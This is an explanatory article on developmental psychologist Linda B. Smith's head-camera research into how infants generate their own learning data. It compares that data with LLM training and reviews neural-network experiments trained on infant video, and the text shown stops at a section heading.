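# Linda B. Smith on infant learning, data efficiency and whether AI systems understand

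## Smith's claim and the data gap behind it

Linda B. Smith is a developmental psychologist at Indiana University who studies how infants come to recognise objects and learn their names. She pioneered the use of head cameras, small video cameras worn in a hat or headband that record a baby's day from the baby's point of view. She and her colleague Chen Yu set up the Home-View Project, which by 2018 had nearly 500 hours of this video from more than 100 babies aged three weeks to two years, according to *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on an award address she gave that year. In talks and interviews since then, she has used these recordings to argue that the kind of data children get lets them learn from far less of it than AI models do.

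The head cameras came out of an older dispute about innate knowledge. In the Santa Fe Institute's podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, Smith recalled that major theorists, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, had declared one thing after another unlearnable, especially language, and had concluded that infants must have the knowledge pre-wired. This argument assumes that the input holds too little information for any general learner to work with, but Smith complained that nobody had measured the input: "we had no idea what the data are." Most people assumed that everyday experience is so plentiful that its statistics are roughly the same for everyone. The recordings showed that a young baby's visual world differs a great deal from an adult's.

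The success of AI language models has since changed the dispute. Michael Frank, a Stanford University psychologist who also collects head-camera video and appeared in the same podcast, called the formal arguments against learning grammar from data "fundamentally wrong", because fairly unstructured models now produce grammatical language after training on enough text. But these models train on thousands of times more language than any child hears. Their success proves that grammar can be learned from text, and leaves open whether it can be learned from as little language as a child hears. A defender of innate knowledge can accept that proof and still argue that children hear too little language to learn grammar from data alone.

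### Pretraining and data efficiency

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Engineers later adapt it to particular tasks. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its internal numbers start out random, so its first predictions are useless. After each prediction, the training program looks up the token that actually followed and shifts the internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable next time. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual token. The penalty is 0.69 when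 p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Pretraining repeats this process many times to lower the average penalty.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these internal numbers and was pretrained on more than 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *A Full Description of an LLM* on the website If Anyone Builds It. The text arrives in no helpful order. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares the procedure to sitting a baby in front of a browser that loads random web pages all day, which could be technical manuals or sites for young children.

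Data efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of training data. A clean comparison either gives two learners the same data to see which does better, or sets them the same standard to see which needs less data to reach it. In the familiar comparison between children and LLMs, neither the data nor the standard is the same. The language a child has heard by some age is compared with the text a company used to train some model, although the child and the model end up able to do different things.

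### The gap as arithmetic

The figures come from Frank, not from Smith. In the podcast he estimated that a five-year-old has heard perhaps 60 million words, which he called a high estimate, and that the newest models of the time trained on 10 trillion or more. Companies keep the exact number secret. The division is short:

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 170,000

That is a little over five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Frank said "five to six", and the upper end is right for a child who hears much less speech.

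Frank had explained the basis for these estimates about a year earlier, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He took one million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, which gives 60 million by the age of five. In homes with little talk, the rate may be a tenth of that, or about 6 million words by the same age. For adults he added reading, so a twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have met 400 million words in all. The table divides the size of several training sets by each of these three totals.

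| Training data | Source of the training figure | Five-year-old, 60 million words | Five-year-old, 6 million words | Well-read twenty-year-old, 400 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 500 billion tokens | Frank | 8,300 | 83,000 | 1,250 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion | Frank | 17,000 | 170,000 | 2,500 |
| Leaked figure for an industry model, 3.6 trillion | Frank | 60,000 | 600,000 | 9,000 |
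| Recent models in the podcast, 10 trillion or more | Santa Fe Institute | 170,000 | 1.7 million | 25,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion | If Anyone Builds It | 260,000 | 2.6 million | 39,000 |

The human columns count words and the models' figures count tokens, so the ratios are somewhat high. A common rule of thumb is that four tokens of English equal about three words, which lowers the 170,000 ratio to about 125,000 and makes no substantive difference. Age makes little difference either. At one million words a month, a twelve-year-old has heard 144 million words, and Llama's training set is still over 100,000 times larger. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time, so the figure belongs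 with the second row of the table and is small compared with later models.

In every column, the ratio grows about thirtyfold from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, although children did not become more efficient. It grew because developers used more text to get better models, so it reflects how much data companies chose to use as well as how much a model needs. The ratio also doesn't account for things the LLM learned that a five-year-old couldn't, such as computer code. Anyone who quotes 170,000 as the factor by which children are better learners is reading too much into it.

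Comparing children and models on similar amounts of data is a much fairer test than the overall ratio. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing some 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, turns into "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). But GPT-2 is one old design that wasn't built for small datasets, and others might do better. A yearly competition called BabyLM was set up to find out, and its entrants have trained models on fixed sets of 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited entries for a fourth round with a new multilingual track.

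Frank's paper also mentions contrary evidence that small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in a restricted vocabulary, show surprising competence. However, an LLM wrote those stories, so the much larger body of text used to train that LLM had already shaped what the small models learned from.

### What a word count leaves out

Children are less short of data when their other senses are counted along with the words they hear. They also see, touch, taste and smell the things that people around them talk about, and sight supplies far more data than speech. One commenter under the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* put vision at more than 99 per cent of the sensory data going to the brain. The commenter gave that figure from memory without checking it, but the exact share hardly matters here. A child who is awake twelve hours a day has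 had almost 22,000 hours of sight by the age of five. Even at one image per second, that is 79 million images, more than the number of words in Frank's high estimate.

It is unclear whether the extra input explains the child's success. Frank's paper lists three explanations for the gap, which may all be true. Evolution may have equipped infants with knowledge of objects and people, or with brains that acquire it quickly. The senses may supply meanings that text alone cannot. And children get much of their language in conversation, from adults who simplify it and respond to them. He also warns that part of the gap may come from testing, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give LLMs hard ones. In the podcast, he was skeptical of the simplest version of the sensory explanation, because adding pictures to the commercial models of the time had not made them much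 better at reasoning about the physical world.

Smith leans more clearly towards data. Asked in the same podcast whether AI was missing something more fundamental than data, she said she did not think so and called the data AI's "biggest fail point". By better data she meant input from several senses at once, taken directly from the world in the order it happens. Frank's point about pictures does not refute this, because a captioned web photograph is not the sort of visual experience she has in mind, but it does show that "add vision" is too crude a summary of her position.

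A word count also hides repetition. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025), which Smith co-authored, starts from an old diary study in which the psychologist Carolyn Mervis tracked everything her one-year-old son's family called "duck". The three objects that dominated were a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser, a set one would not choose for teaching anybody what a duck is.

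For the new paper, the researchers looked for the same pattern in head-camera video from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months, recorded at 87 mealtimes. For eight common categories, such as cup, spoon and chair, they counted how often each individual object, or instance, came into view. On average, a child's most frequent instance made up 48 per cent of that child's experience of the category, and the top three made up 78 per cent. Whether this is "small data" therefore depends on whether one counts objects or views of them. An infant sees few distinct cups, but it sees its own cup upright, upside down, half hidden and on the floor, which yields a great many different images.

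### One tractor

Smith's favourite evidence for children's efficiency is one-shot category learning, in which children, from about the age of two, extend a name correctly to a whole category after meeting a single instance. In her 2018 address she described a two-year-old who sees a tractor for the first time, a John Deere working in a field, while somebody repeats that it is a tractor. From then on, she said, the child will very probably recognise tractors of all kinds, including antique ones, other makes and even ride-on mowers, but will not mistake a tank or a backhoe for one.

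The Association for Psychological Science report equates the ability with the shape bias, the tendency to extend a name to objects of the same shape and ignore their colour or size. More precisely, the bias is one way of getting the ability. A child who already expects things with the same name to have the same shape can ignore the green paint on the first tractor, so one example is enough.

Newborns cannot do this, and children acquire the ability over roughly their first 30 months. Smith was among the researchers who found training exercises that make the shape bias appear 6 to 10 months early. Experience can therefore speed up its development, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed biological timetable, although the exercises do not show that experience alone is enough. The National Academy of Sciences' profile *Linda B. Smith* credits her with showing that few-shot learning of object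 names, which uses a few examples instead of one, "is itself learned".

The child in the tractor story learns "tractor" from one tractor, but only after two years or more of looking at things and hearing their names. After pretraining, LLMs can also often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, but in Frank's account this ability appears only at very large scales of training data. In both cases the quick learning depends on a long, slow stage before it, and one should compare those slow stages. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 30 million words in thirty months, in addition to everything the child sees and handles in that time. GPT-3's pretraining took 500 billion tokens.

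### Smith's public statements, 2018 to 2025

Smith has made the argument to psychologists and to AI researchers, with some changes of emphasis. In the 2018 address, she contrasted infants' experience with the image collections that engineers used to train computer vision, and made a hopeful prediction about machines that learn from infant video. In 2022 she took part in a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research.

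In December 2023 she gave an invited talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its title, her best known, begins with "Coherence statistics" and ends with "why young humans are much smarter than current AI". "Current AI" meant the AI of 2023, and the abstract is about sparsity and offers no test of smartness. She wrote that the world supplies masses of data but little of it bears on any one thing, and that the way infants generate their own experience gives a solution. This sparsity differs from the shortage in Frank's figures, because Frank counts all the words a child hears, whereas Smith asks how a child learns "pizza" when pizza seldom comes up. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) reported three principles of human learning from the talk: the learner's control of its input, the order of experience and its grouping into episodes.

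In April 2024 *Nature* published Smith's commentary, *Can lessons from infants solve the problems of data-greedy AI?* (2024), on a model that other researchers had trained on one infant's recordings. She framed the title as a question, and in her summary she referred only to "potentially exploitable" statistics in real-life experience. She also discussed this line of work with Scientific American and the *New York Times*, whose article The Star republished in May as *From baby talk to baby artificial intelligence* (2024). Her fullest remarks on AI are in the Santa Fe podcast, from about the same time.

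Smith gave a keynote at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), held in Honolulu from 19 to 23 October 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at ICCV 2025* (2025). The conference programme lists the talk, *The efficiency of learner generated experiences*, with a biography but no abstract. The title keeps her claim about efficiency but drops the comparison of who is smarter. Her recordings can support the efficiency claim much better than that comparison.

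Smith argues that children can learn from so little data because their own looking, moving and handling of things, together with the people around them, produce data that suit what they are ready to learn next. In her view, AI models need so much more mainly because their training data lack that structure, and better data would help them more than a larger amount of the same kind.

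## How infants produce the data they learn from

Smith describes early learning as a loop. What children know and can do shapes what they do next, their actions determine what they see, hear and feel, and the new input changes what they know. On the Santa Fe Institute's podcast, she said that "the very same brain that's doing the learning" also generates the data, so the next input is related to how far the child's learning has progressed. Suppose a one-year-old discovers that the lid comes off a pot. She pulls it off repeatedly, tries other lids, and hears her father talk about lids while she does it. When she loses interest in lids, she moves on and her data change. A language model in ordinary pretraining doesn't influence its data in this way, because engineers choose the text and the next passage is the same whether the model predicted the last one well or badly.

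She had described the loop at more length in her talk at the 2022 Santa Fe workshop, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) summarised in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*. She defended three theses: bodily development determines which data infants have access to, behaviour creates data for learning in real time, and space, time and context constrain systems of knowledge. The loop therefore operates over both months and seconds. An infant gains new views as its neck and back strengthen over months, and a child who turns a toy over sees its underside within seconds. Space, time and context matter on both timescales, because a child can only learn from what is around it, and things that belong together, such as bowls and breakfast, tend to appear together.

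At NeurIPS in 2023, Smith arranged her evidence under the three principles of control, order and episodes. According to AIhub, she proposed there that rapid learning needs an "alliance" between the mechanisms that generate the data and the mechanisms that learn from them.

### Simple edges in the first months

Her evidence for early control concerns edges, the lines where brightness changes sharply, such as the border between a dark window frame and the sky. The first stage of the visual cortex picks out edges, and early visual experience tunes the cells that do this. In the laboratory, young infants who see two patterns side by side look longer at the one with high contrast and just a few long edges. This is weak evidence of what they see in daily life, since homes may not offer many such patterns and a two-month-old can't go looking for them.

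*An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Smith, examined what infants see at home. Ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks and ten adults in Bloomington, Indiana, wore head cameras during their ordinary day. The adults were university employees whom the team recruited separately, not the infants' caregivers, as Indiana University's news report calls them, so their homes may have differed from the infants' homes. The researchers took 25,000 still images per group from about 72 hours of video. They measured how few edges each image had, to what extent those edges ran in one direction, how strong the contrast was, and how much of it came from coarse shapes instead of fine detail.

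The two groups' images differed only a little on any single measure, but the difference became clear when the researchers combined all four. A sorting algorithm put 73 per cent of the infant images and 52 per cent of the adult images in a group with few edges in few directions. Simple views are therefore common for adults too, but infants get about 40 per cent more of them. The team also checked the content of the images that were both simplest and easiest to see. Over 80 per cent of those from infants contained windows, doors, walls or lights, compared with 30 per cent of those from adults. Such views lasted an average of 19 seconds at a stretch for infants and 14.5 seconds for adults. The team estimated that by the age of three months an infant has been awake for about 720 hours and has had simple views for 528 of them.

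The bias toward simple images comes from where the infant's head is pointing, not from the blurry eyesight of young infants. The camera's images were already simple before any blur was added. When the researchers applied a filter that imitates the vision of an eight-week-old, the share of infant images in each group changed by less than 1 per cent. The filter made the adult images simpler, but still not as simple as the unfiltered infant images.

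It is unclear whether infants or adults direct the infants' view towards simple patterns. Infants this young depend on adults to put them somewhere, and a baby on its back faces the ceiling whatever it prefers to look at. Anderson and colleagues suggest that infants may turn slowly towards patterns they like, or may keep looking at a simple pattern already in view without fussing, so that adults have no reason to move them. Smith thinks parents have some implicit knowledge of where their babies like to be. "Mom's not gonna bother you if you're not fussing," she told Indiana University. If so, a two-month-old controls its view largely by whether it complains, a weaker form of control than the NeurIPS principle suggests. Comparing infants with adults who walk around the house cannot separate the baby's preference from its placement. A camera in the same baby seat, pointing in random directions,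 would be a closer comparison.

Smith's lab and its collaborators made the same kind of recordings in a crowded fishing village in Chennai, India, where there is little electricity and much of life happens outdoors. The views of 6- and 12-month-olds there looked very different from those in Bloomington, but the youngest infants in both places saw similar simple, high-contrast patterns. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to American houses, but it could still come from how babies are placed, since they presumably spend a good deal of time on their backs in both places.

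Laboratory evidence from realistic pictures is less favourable. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a scene did not predict how long the younger infants looked at it, and the older infants seemed to prefer busier scenes. The younger infants may have been unable to see some of the edges, so the result does not settle the matter. But the preference that researchers find with stripes and checkerboards does not automatically apply to real scenes.

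There is good reason to think vision in these months matters. In the podcast, Smith cited Daphne Maurer's research on babies born with cataracts, whose perception of faces suffers for life if surgeons don't remove the cataracts before about four months. But those babies missed nearly all clear vision, so their case doesn't show that the brain needs simple edges in particular. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether it does, and how much exposure to them it would need.

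### From faces to hands

The order in which infants experience things is easier to document. For *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) analysed over 72,000 head-camera images from 22 infants. Faces were in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest infants, at about one month, but only 5 minutes for the oldest, at 11 months. The faces belonged to few people, were close up and usually showed both eyes.

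According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, people appear in head-camera images as often for two-year-olds as for newborns, but for older children the visible part is often a hand. In more than 85 per cent of the images that include hands, they are touching or manipulating an object. AIhub reported from Smith's talk that by 12 months, children spend a third of their time looking at hands.

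Much of what infants see depends on their posture. In her 2022 talk, Smith said that infants of one to three months can do little to change their view except move their eyes, and their parents' faces are close above them. At 8 to 10 months they crawl with their heads down and mostly see things on or near the floor. Frank said on the podcast that babies at this stage live in a "world of knees". Between 12 and 18 months they start to walk, and they see wider scenes that they choose by where they go. The review *What have we learned about infant visual attention* links the same shift to motor development, since caregivers cradle young infants and so fill their view with faces, while infants who can sit and move find other things to look at. This sequence follows from the growth of the child's body, so parents don't have to plan it.

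These figures measure what was in the head camera's view. The footage doesn't show whether the infant was looking at a face or at the lamp beside it. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* raises this problem and cites eye-tracking evidence that infants who hear a name during toy play tend to settle on one of the objects in front of them instead of scanning them all. The faces and hands were still there for the infant to see, but head-camera footage alone can't establish that infants spent "a third of their time looking" at them.

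Smith thinks the order of these experiences helps babies learn. A baby in a seat or on a shoulder sees images that change extremely slowly, which she considers good for extracting information. By three months, before they can move around by themselves, babies recognise their parents' faces and can tell dogs from cats. Smith said in the podcast that evolution takes the baby "on a little walk through the solution space", giving it one part of the problem at a time. This would explain why human babies are so slow to move when horses are born ready to run, which she has wondered about since graduate school. She described the explanation to Indiana University as "a story that could be told".

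Recordings can show that infants' experiences come in a certain order, but it is hard to show that children learn better because of it, since researchers cannot rearrange a child's development. At the Santa Fe workshop, Smith offered some indirect evidence: children with Down syndrome who reach their motor milestones also tend to reach their cognitive ones, and physical therapy can improve their muscle tone. But a more severe form of the condition might delay both, so the correlation alone does not show that movement helps cognition. She also said that there are several routes to learning, and that blind children can use touch in place of sight. This supports the value of active exploration, but it also means that the usual progression from faces to hands cannot be essential. To test the effect of order directly, researchers have turned to neural networks, which they can train on the same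 infant images in any order.

### Names within a single meal

Even a child with good views of a cup has to connect it with the word "cup", and people say the name of any particular object surprisingly rarely. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (Clerkin and Smith, 2022) reports how often this happened for 40 kinds of object whose names at least half of infants understand by 18 months. It used the same 87 mealtimes in which Ramirez and colleagues later counted individual cups and spoons. On average, an object came into view at 45 per cent of meals, someone said its name at 7 per cent, and both happened at 5 per cent. At five meals a day, an infant would both see a given object and hear its name at about ten meals in forty days.

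The few meals where someone named an object were better for learning than these averages suggest. A named object was in view at some point in the same meal about three-quarters of the time. At meals where an object appeared and someone named it, the object was in view for three minutes on average, and people said its name an average of 3.4 times, with a median of two. For 23 of the 40 objects, at least one meal included both the object and four or more uses of its name.

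Clerkin and Smith explain how this could be enough. Adults can store a new association after one event with the help of the hippocampus, a brain structure that is still immature in infants. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, normally needs many repetitions, but it can learn something new quickly by attaching it to a well-established memory that is active at the time. On their account, an infant sees cups at meal after meal, usually without hearing the word, and slowly builds a strong visual memory of them. Then, at one meal, somebody says "cup" several times while a cup is in view. Seeing the cup reactivates the memory, and the infant attaches the name to it. Building the visual memory requires no language, so counting the words a child has heard leaves out that part of the learning.

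Bananas don't fit this very well. Both the fruit and its name were rare at these meals, and the fruit was mostly mashed or cut up. Yet in other studies, infants of this age look at a picture of a banana when they hear the word. They may learn the word at other times of day. Clerkin and Smith prefer the idea that the older memory includes the taste, smell and feel of mashed banana, and that infants link both the name and the look of a whole banana to that memory.

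The study measured the data available to the infants but did not test whether they learned from it. It counted a name and an object as occurring together if both came up during the same meal, even minutes apart, on the reasoning that an infant can keep an object in mind. AIhub took Smith's talk to mean that a child needs only one episode in which someone names a pizza to know for life what a pizza is. This is a hypothesis, and Clerkin and Smith call for computer models and experiments to test it.

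Smith has since used episodes to explain more than how children learn names. In *Episodes of experience and generative intelligence*, a two-page article, Smith and Karmazyn-Raz (2022) ask how toddlers apply what they know in new ways, and suggest that the answer will lie in the "coherence statistics" of individual episodes. The term covers several patterns that appear when one event leads to another. In *Sampling statistics are like story creation*, Karmazyn-Raz and Smith looked for these patterns in ten minutes of free play between parents and toddlers of about 21 months, in a room with 32 toys. A few toys accounted for a large part of the play and most got little (a Zipfian distribution). Players took up toys in bursts, and their choices formed a connected network, much as the events in a story do. Toddlers and parents therefore do produce episodes with this structure, but it is still a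 conjecture that the structure is what lets a child use old knowledge in a new situation.

### Toy play with a parent

Parents help produce the data too, since they carry the baby around and do most of the talking. Smith's toy-play experiments with Chen Yu examine their contribution most closely. Yu and Smith (2012) reported the main one in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, with six parents and their children, who were about 18 months old. The experimenters taught each parent made-up names for nine new toys and asked them to use the names and play naturally, without mentioning a test. Parent and child sat at a small white table, both wearing head cameras. They played with three toys at a time, switching sets after about a minute, and used each set twice.

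Right after the play, an experimenter showed the child three toys on a tray and asked for one by name. Coders who did not know the right answer judged from the video which toy the child looked at. The experimenter tested each name twice, and a name counted as learned only if the child was right both times. Children learned 5.5 of the nine names on average, compared with about one expected from guessing.

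Yu and Smith then re-examined the play video to see what was in the child's view whenever a parent named a toy. The named toy filled 6.3 per cent of the child's image on average when the child learned the name, and about 4 per cent when the child did not, which is roughly what a toy filled when nobody was naming anything. A toy that fills 6 per cent of the image stands out from everything else on the table. By a strict definition, a single toy dominated almost 40 per cent of the children's images and 5 per cent of the parents', although they sat at the same table. The child was holding the dominant toy about half the time, and a toddler's short arms bring whatever it holds close to its eyes. The Association for Psychological Science quoted Smith in 2018 as saying that toddlers create "clean images of single objects" in this way, and that they learn a name much better when a parent says it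 at such a moment.

A second experiment in Pereira, Smith and Yu (2013), *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning*, found the same thing with 12 toddlers and six toys. The children had to pick out the named toy, which was harder than just looking at it, and they learned 1.58 names on average, compared with 0.67 expected by chance. When they learned a name, the named toy had been larger in their view than the other toys from six seconds before the parent spoke until five seconds after. When they didn't, it had been larger only from three seconds before until one second after. How often parents said a name had no such consistent effect, since they said the learned names less often than the unlearned ones in the first experiment but more often in the second.

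Both samples are small, although each child contributed thousands of video frames. The head camera is less of a problem here than in the home recordings, because in an earlier check toddlers' eyes and heads pointed the same way in 87 per cent of frames during this kind of play. A bigger problem, as Yu and Smith point out, is that the results are correlational. A child who likes a toy will hold it close and may also remember its name better because it likes the toy. The large, clean image would then reflect the child's interest without causing the learning.

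An infant can tell which toy a parent is attending to by watching the parent's hands, because people look at what they are handling. A hand on a toy also shows what the parent is attending to much more exactly than a glance does. Psychologists had long assumed that infants follow the direction of an adult's eyes. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, fitted eye trackers to 17 parents and their one-year-olds as they played at a table. The infants looked at their parent's face only 12 per cent of the time, while parents looked at the infant's face 37 per cent of the time. Yet both were looking at the same toy at the same moment for a third of the session.

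Infants started 46 per cent of the longer spells of shared attention and parents 54 per cent, a difference too small to be significant. When parents followed their child's lead, they used the child's face as well as its hands, so mainly infants reach shared attention without following gaze. Playing with new toys at a table also encourages handling. Yu and Smith knew of no direct evidence on how much of a toddler's day is like this, although meals and getting dressed plainly involve a lot of handling.

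More recently, Yu, now at the University of Texas at Austin, had parents read a picture book to their toddlers while both wore eye trackers. Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Baby Geniuses* that the children's pointing clarified which picture a word referred to more than their parents' pointing did, and that children learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. These findings agree with the toy studies and have the same weakness, because children presumably point at what already interests them.

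Toddlers also seem to choose their views of a single toy. In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, they mostly turned objects around the longest axis while keeping that axis level or upright. Long edges in those two directions are the easiest to see, so toddlers may be using their hands the way young infants use their heads, to look at what they can see clearly.

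At the 2022 workshop, someone asked Smith how well researchers could separate the effects of these factors, such as holding an object and keeping head and eyes in line. She replied that it would be difficult, and that the answer might not tell us much, because the factors depend so heavily on one another. That fairly describes ordinary play, where a child who picks up a toy also steadies its head, blocks out the other toys and gives its parent something to talk about. But an experimenter could name a toy while holding it close to a child's eyes, without letting the child hold it. Without such experiments, we can't tell whether children learn more because they produced the view themselves or only because the view was good.

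## What happens when machines are trained on infant experience

By 2018, Smith's research had left her confident that machines may become one-shot category learners if engineers simply feed them infant head-camera images, according to the Association for Psychological Science's report on her award address. The wording, including the awkward pairing of "confident" with "may", is the reporter's. One could test the idea by training a network on infant video, showing it one tractor, and seeing whether it picks out other tractors. Researchers have mostly run easier tests of whether a network learns more from infant data than from other data, and how much it can learn from infant data alone.

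The toy-play experiments did not show whether close-up views help toddlers learn names or only reflect toddlers' interest in a toy. Networks can also help answer this question, because interest in a toy does not affect what they learn. If a network learns more from close-up views, the images themselves must be responsible.

### The toddler's view and the parent's view

*A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared image-recognition networks trained on toddlers' views with networks trained on their parents' views. Smith was not an author, but Chen Yu was. Each of 34 parent-toddler pairs played on a floor scattered with 24 toys while both wore head cameras and eye trackers. The team recorded 212 minutes of video, including 1,459 moments when a parent named a toy. They took three seconds of video from each moment and trained the networks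 to give the name the parent had said. All the networks were then tested on naming the toys in 3,072 clean photographs taken from many angles.

With 200 naming moments, the networks trained on the toddlers' view named 16.12 per cent of the photographs correctly, and those trained on the parents' view named 8.32 per cent. Guessing would give about 4 per cent. More naming moments improved the first group but not the second.

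The researchers then split the toddlers' data by how large the named toy was in view. Networks scored 30.5 per cent after training on the larger views and 18.8 per cent after training on the smaller ones. Attention could explain part of this gap, because toddlers look longer at large things and the team had blurred each frame away from the point where the child was looking. But among moments when the toddler looked steadily at one toy, large views still led to higher scores than small ones (24.3 per cent against 12.2). Large, clean images therefore help a network even though it had no part in producing them.

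The experiment provides much less evidence about one-shot learning. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, so its vision was already quite good before it received any toddler video. The test photographs also showed the same 24 toys, so the network learned names for individual objects and never had to extend a name to a new object.

### Youngest first

On the Santa Fe Institute's podcast, Smith called the benefit of developmental order "a principle of learning, not a principle of the human brain". If she is right, the order should help a network too. She said that networks pretrained on 400 million infant images, ordered from birth to 12 months, were later better at learning names for actions and objects than networks that got the images in reverse or shuffled order.

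The published experiment was much smaller. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), which Smith co-authored with Sheybani, Hansaria and others, used video from infants aged 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months. Each of the three training stages used 1.45 million frames, or about 13 hours of video. The total was 4.35 million frames, roughly a ninetieth of the 400 million Smith gave. Even her whole collection looks too small to supply 400 million. In her lecture slides *Developing visual environments*, Smith counted 1,000 hours of head-camera video across her projects, which is 108 million frames at 30 a second. She did report the direction of the result correctly.

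The main network learned without labels. The training program divided short clips into small blocks, hid most of the blocks and had the network fill them in. The researchers then tested the network on unrelated videos, including YouTube clips of 101 actions such as riding a horse or playing the flute. In one test, they paired each new clip with the labelled clip that the network represented most similarly, and checked whether both showed the same action. The table gives the percentage of pairs that did. An untrained network scored 10.7%.

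| Order of the training video | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest infants to oldest | 19.3 | 22.3 | 24.2 |
| All ages mixed in every stage | 12.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| Adults, then middle and oldest infants | 12.3 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Oldest infants to youngest | 10.7 | 10.6 | 20.8 |

Developmental order scored highest at every stage, but by the end it was only 1.4 points ahead of the mixed order. The network that began with the oldest infants (bottom row) was no better than an untrained one after two stages. It did nearly all its learning in the third, when it got the youngest infants' video. So the youngest infants' video was much easier to start from.

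Sheybani and colleagues traced this to slowness and simplicity. Training on single frames instead of clips, which removes differences in how fast the scene changes, largely closed the gap between the forward and backward orders. So did training on frames that all had about the same share of edges. This connects the result to the simple views that Smith's group found in young infants' recordings.

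How much the order matters also depends on how engineers train the network. The forward order had a smaller advantage with two other learning methods. With AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the network's internal numbers that copes better with difficult data, the forward and backward networks recognised toys about equally well. The backward network also nearly matched the forward one when it had many more passes over the youngest infants' video. Those extra passes used the same frames, so the forward order reduced training time more than it reduced the amount of data needed. The experiment therefore supports Smith's claim about data efficiency only for learners that can't go over their experience repeatedly. Infants may well be such learners, but the experiment doesn't show that they are.

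Sheybani and colleagues also compare their result with critical periods, and suggest that the earliest experiences themselves limit what a learner can get from later ones. The bottom row of the table is evidence against this. Babies whose cataracts are removed too late have trouble with faces for life, whereas the backward network recovered most of its deficit as soon as it was trained on the simple video.

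Some support comes from outside Smith's group. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, a conference abstract from a Singaporean-funded project, describes a training scheme that begins with a stage modelled on early infant vision and then continues in the standard way. Networks trained this way on infant head-camera video recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given only the standard training.

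### One cup, many views

Smith said in 2018 that babies learn a lot about a few specific things and "a very little about lots and lots of other stuff". By contrast, engineers usually want a training set with as many different examples as possible. Ramirez and colleagues asked whether the infants' lopsided experience might be an advantage. They started from their mealtime images, in which a single cup or chair often made up about half of a child's experience of its category.

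For each child and category, they compared every pair of images by their mix of colours. They then drew a graph with a dot for each image and a line between any two images whose similarity was in the top tenth. They call the graphs "lumpy" because dense clusters of very similar images, perhaps of one cup on one tray, had sparser links to other clusters. About 20 per cent of the images had no links, compared with between 26 and 50 per cent in three kinds of randomised graph. The most frequent object accounted for much of the clustering, but some pairs of its images were very unlike each other.

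They hypothesize that a learner who knows how much one cup's appearance can vary also knows something about how other cups can vary. The links between clusters would then help the learner group different cups into one category. But they compared whole images, so a cluster may reflect the background, such as a kitchen, as much as the cup.

Their machine experiments used computer-generated views of six kinds of object, such as cars and chairs, and photographs of the faces of six kinds of animal, from dogs to Java sparrows, rather than the infants' images. For both objects and animals, they built two training sets of equal size. The two object sets contained the same six instances of each category. In the lumpy set, one instance supplied 35 per cent of each category's images, while in the uniform set each instance supplied a sixth. They trained three types of network on labelled images, 3,600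 of objects or 1,500 of animals, and then tested whether the networks could classify objects and animals that were not in the training sets.

Lumpy training gave better results than uniform training with every network on both kinds of image. After uniform training, one network classified about 57 per cent of the new objects correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Over all 62 training runs, the estimated advantage of the lumpy sets was 3.8, apparently in percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.8. Ramirez and colleagues call this advantage small but meaningful, because the uniform set would usually be expected to give better results.

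This result may not apply to babies, for two reasons. First, the lumpy sets were far more varied than a baby's life. The animal sets still had about 190 individuals per category on average, and few babies meet that many dogs. Second, lumpiness may not be what helped. The lumpy and uniform animal sets were almost equally well connected (6.9 against 6.8) on the colour measure that the team used for the infants' images, yet the networks did better with the lumpy one. According to the paper, lumpiness may just go along with some other property that matters more.

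An earlier study by Bambach, Crandall, Smith and Yu (2018) did use toddlers' own images. According to Sheybani and colleagues, a network learned to classify objects better from head cameras worn by toddlers than from head cameras worn by adults in the same surroundings. Most of the toddlers' images of an object were slight variations of each other, with a long tail of very different ones. But the objects were also much larger in the toddlers' images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this lumpiness from that of size.

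### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

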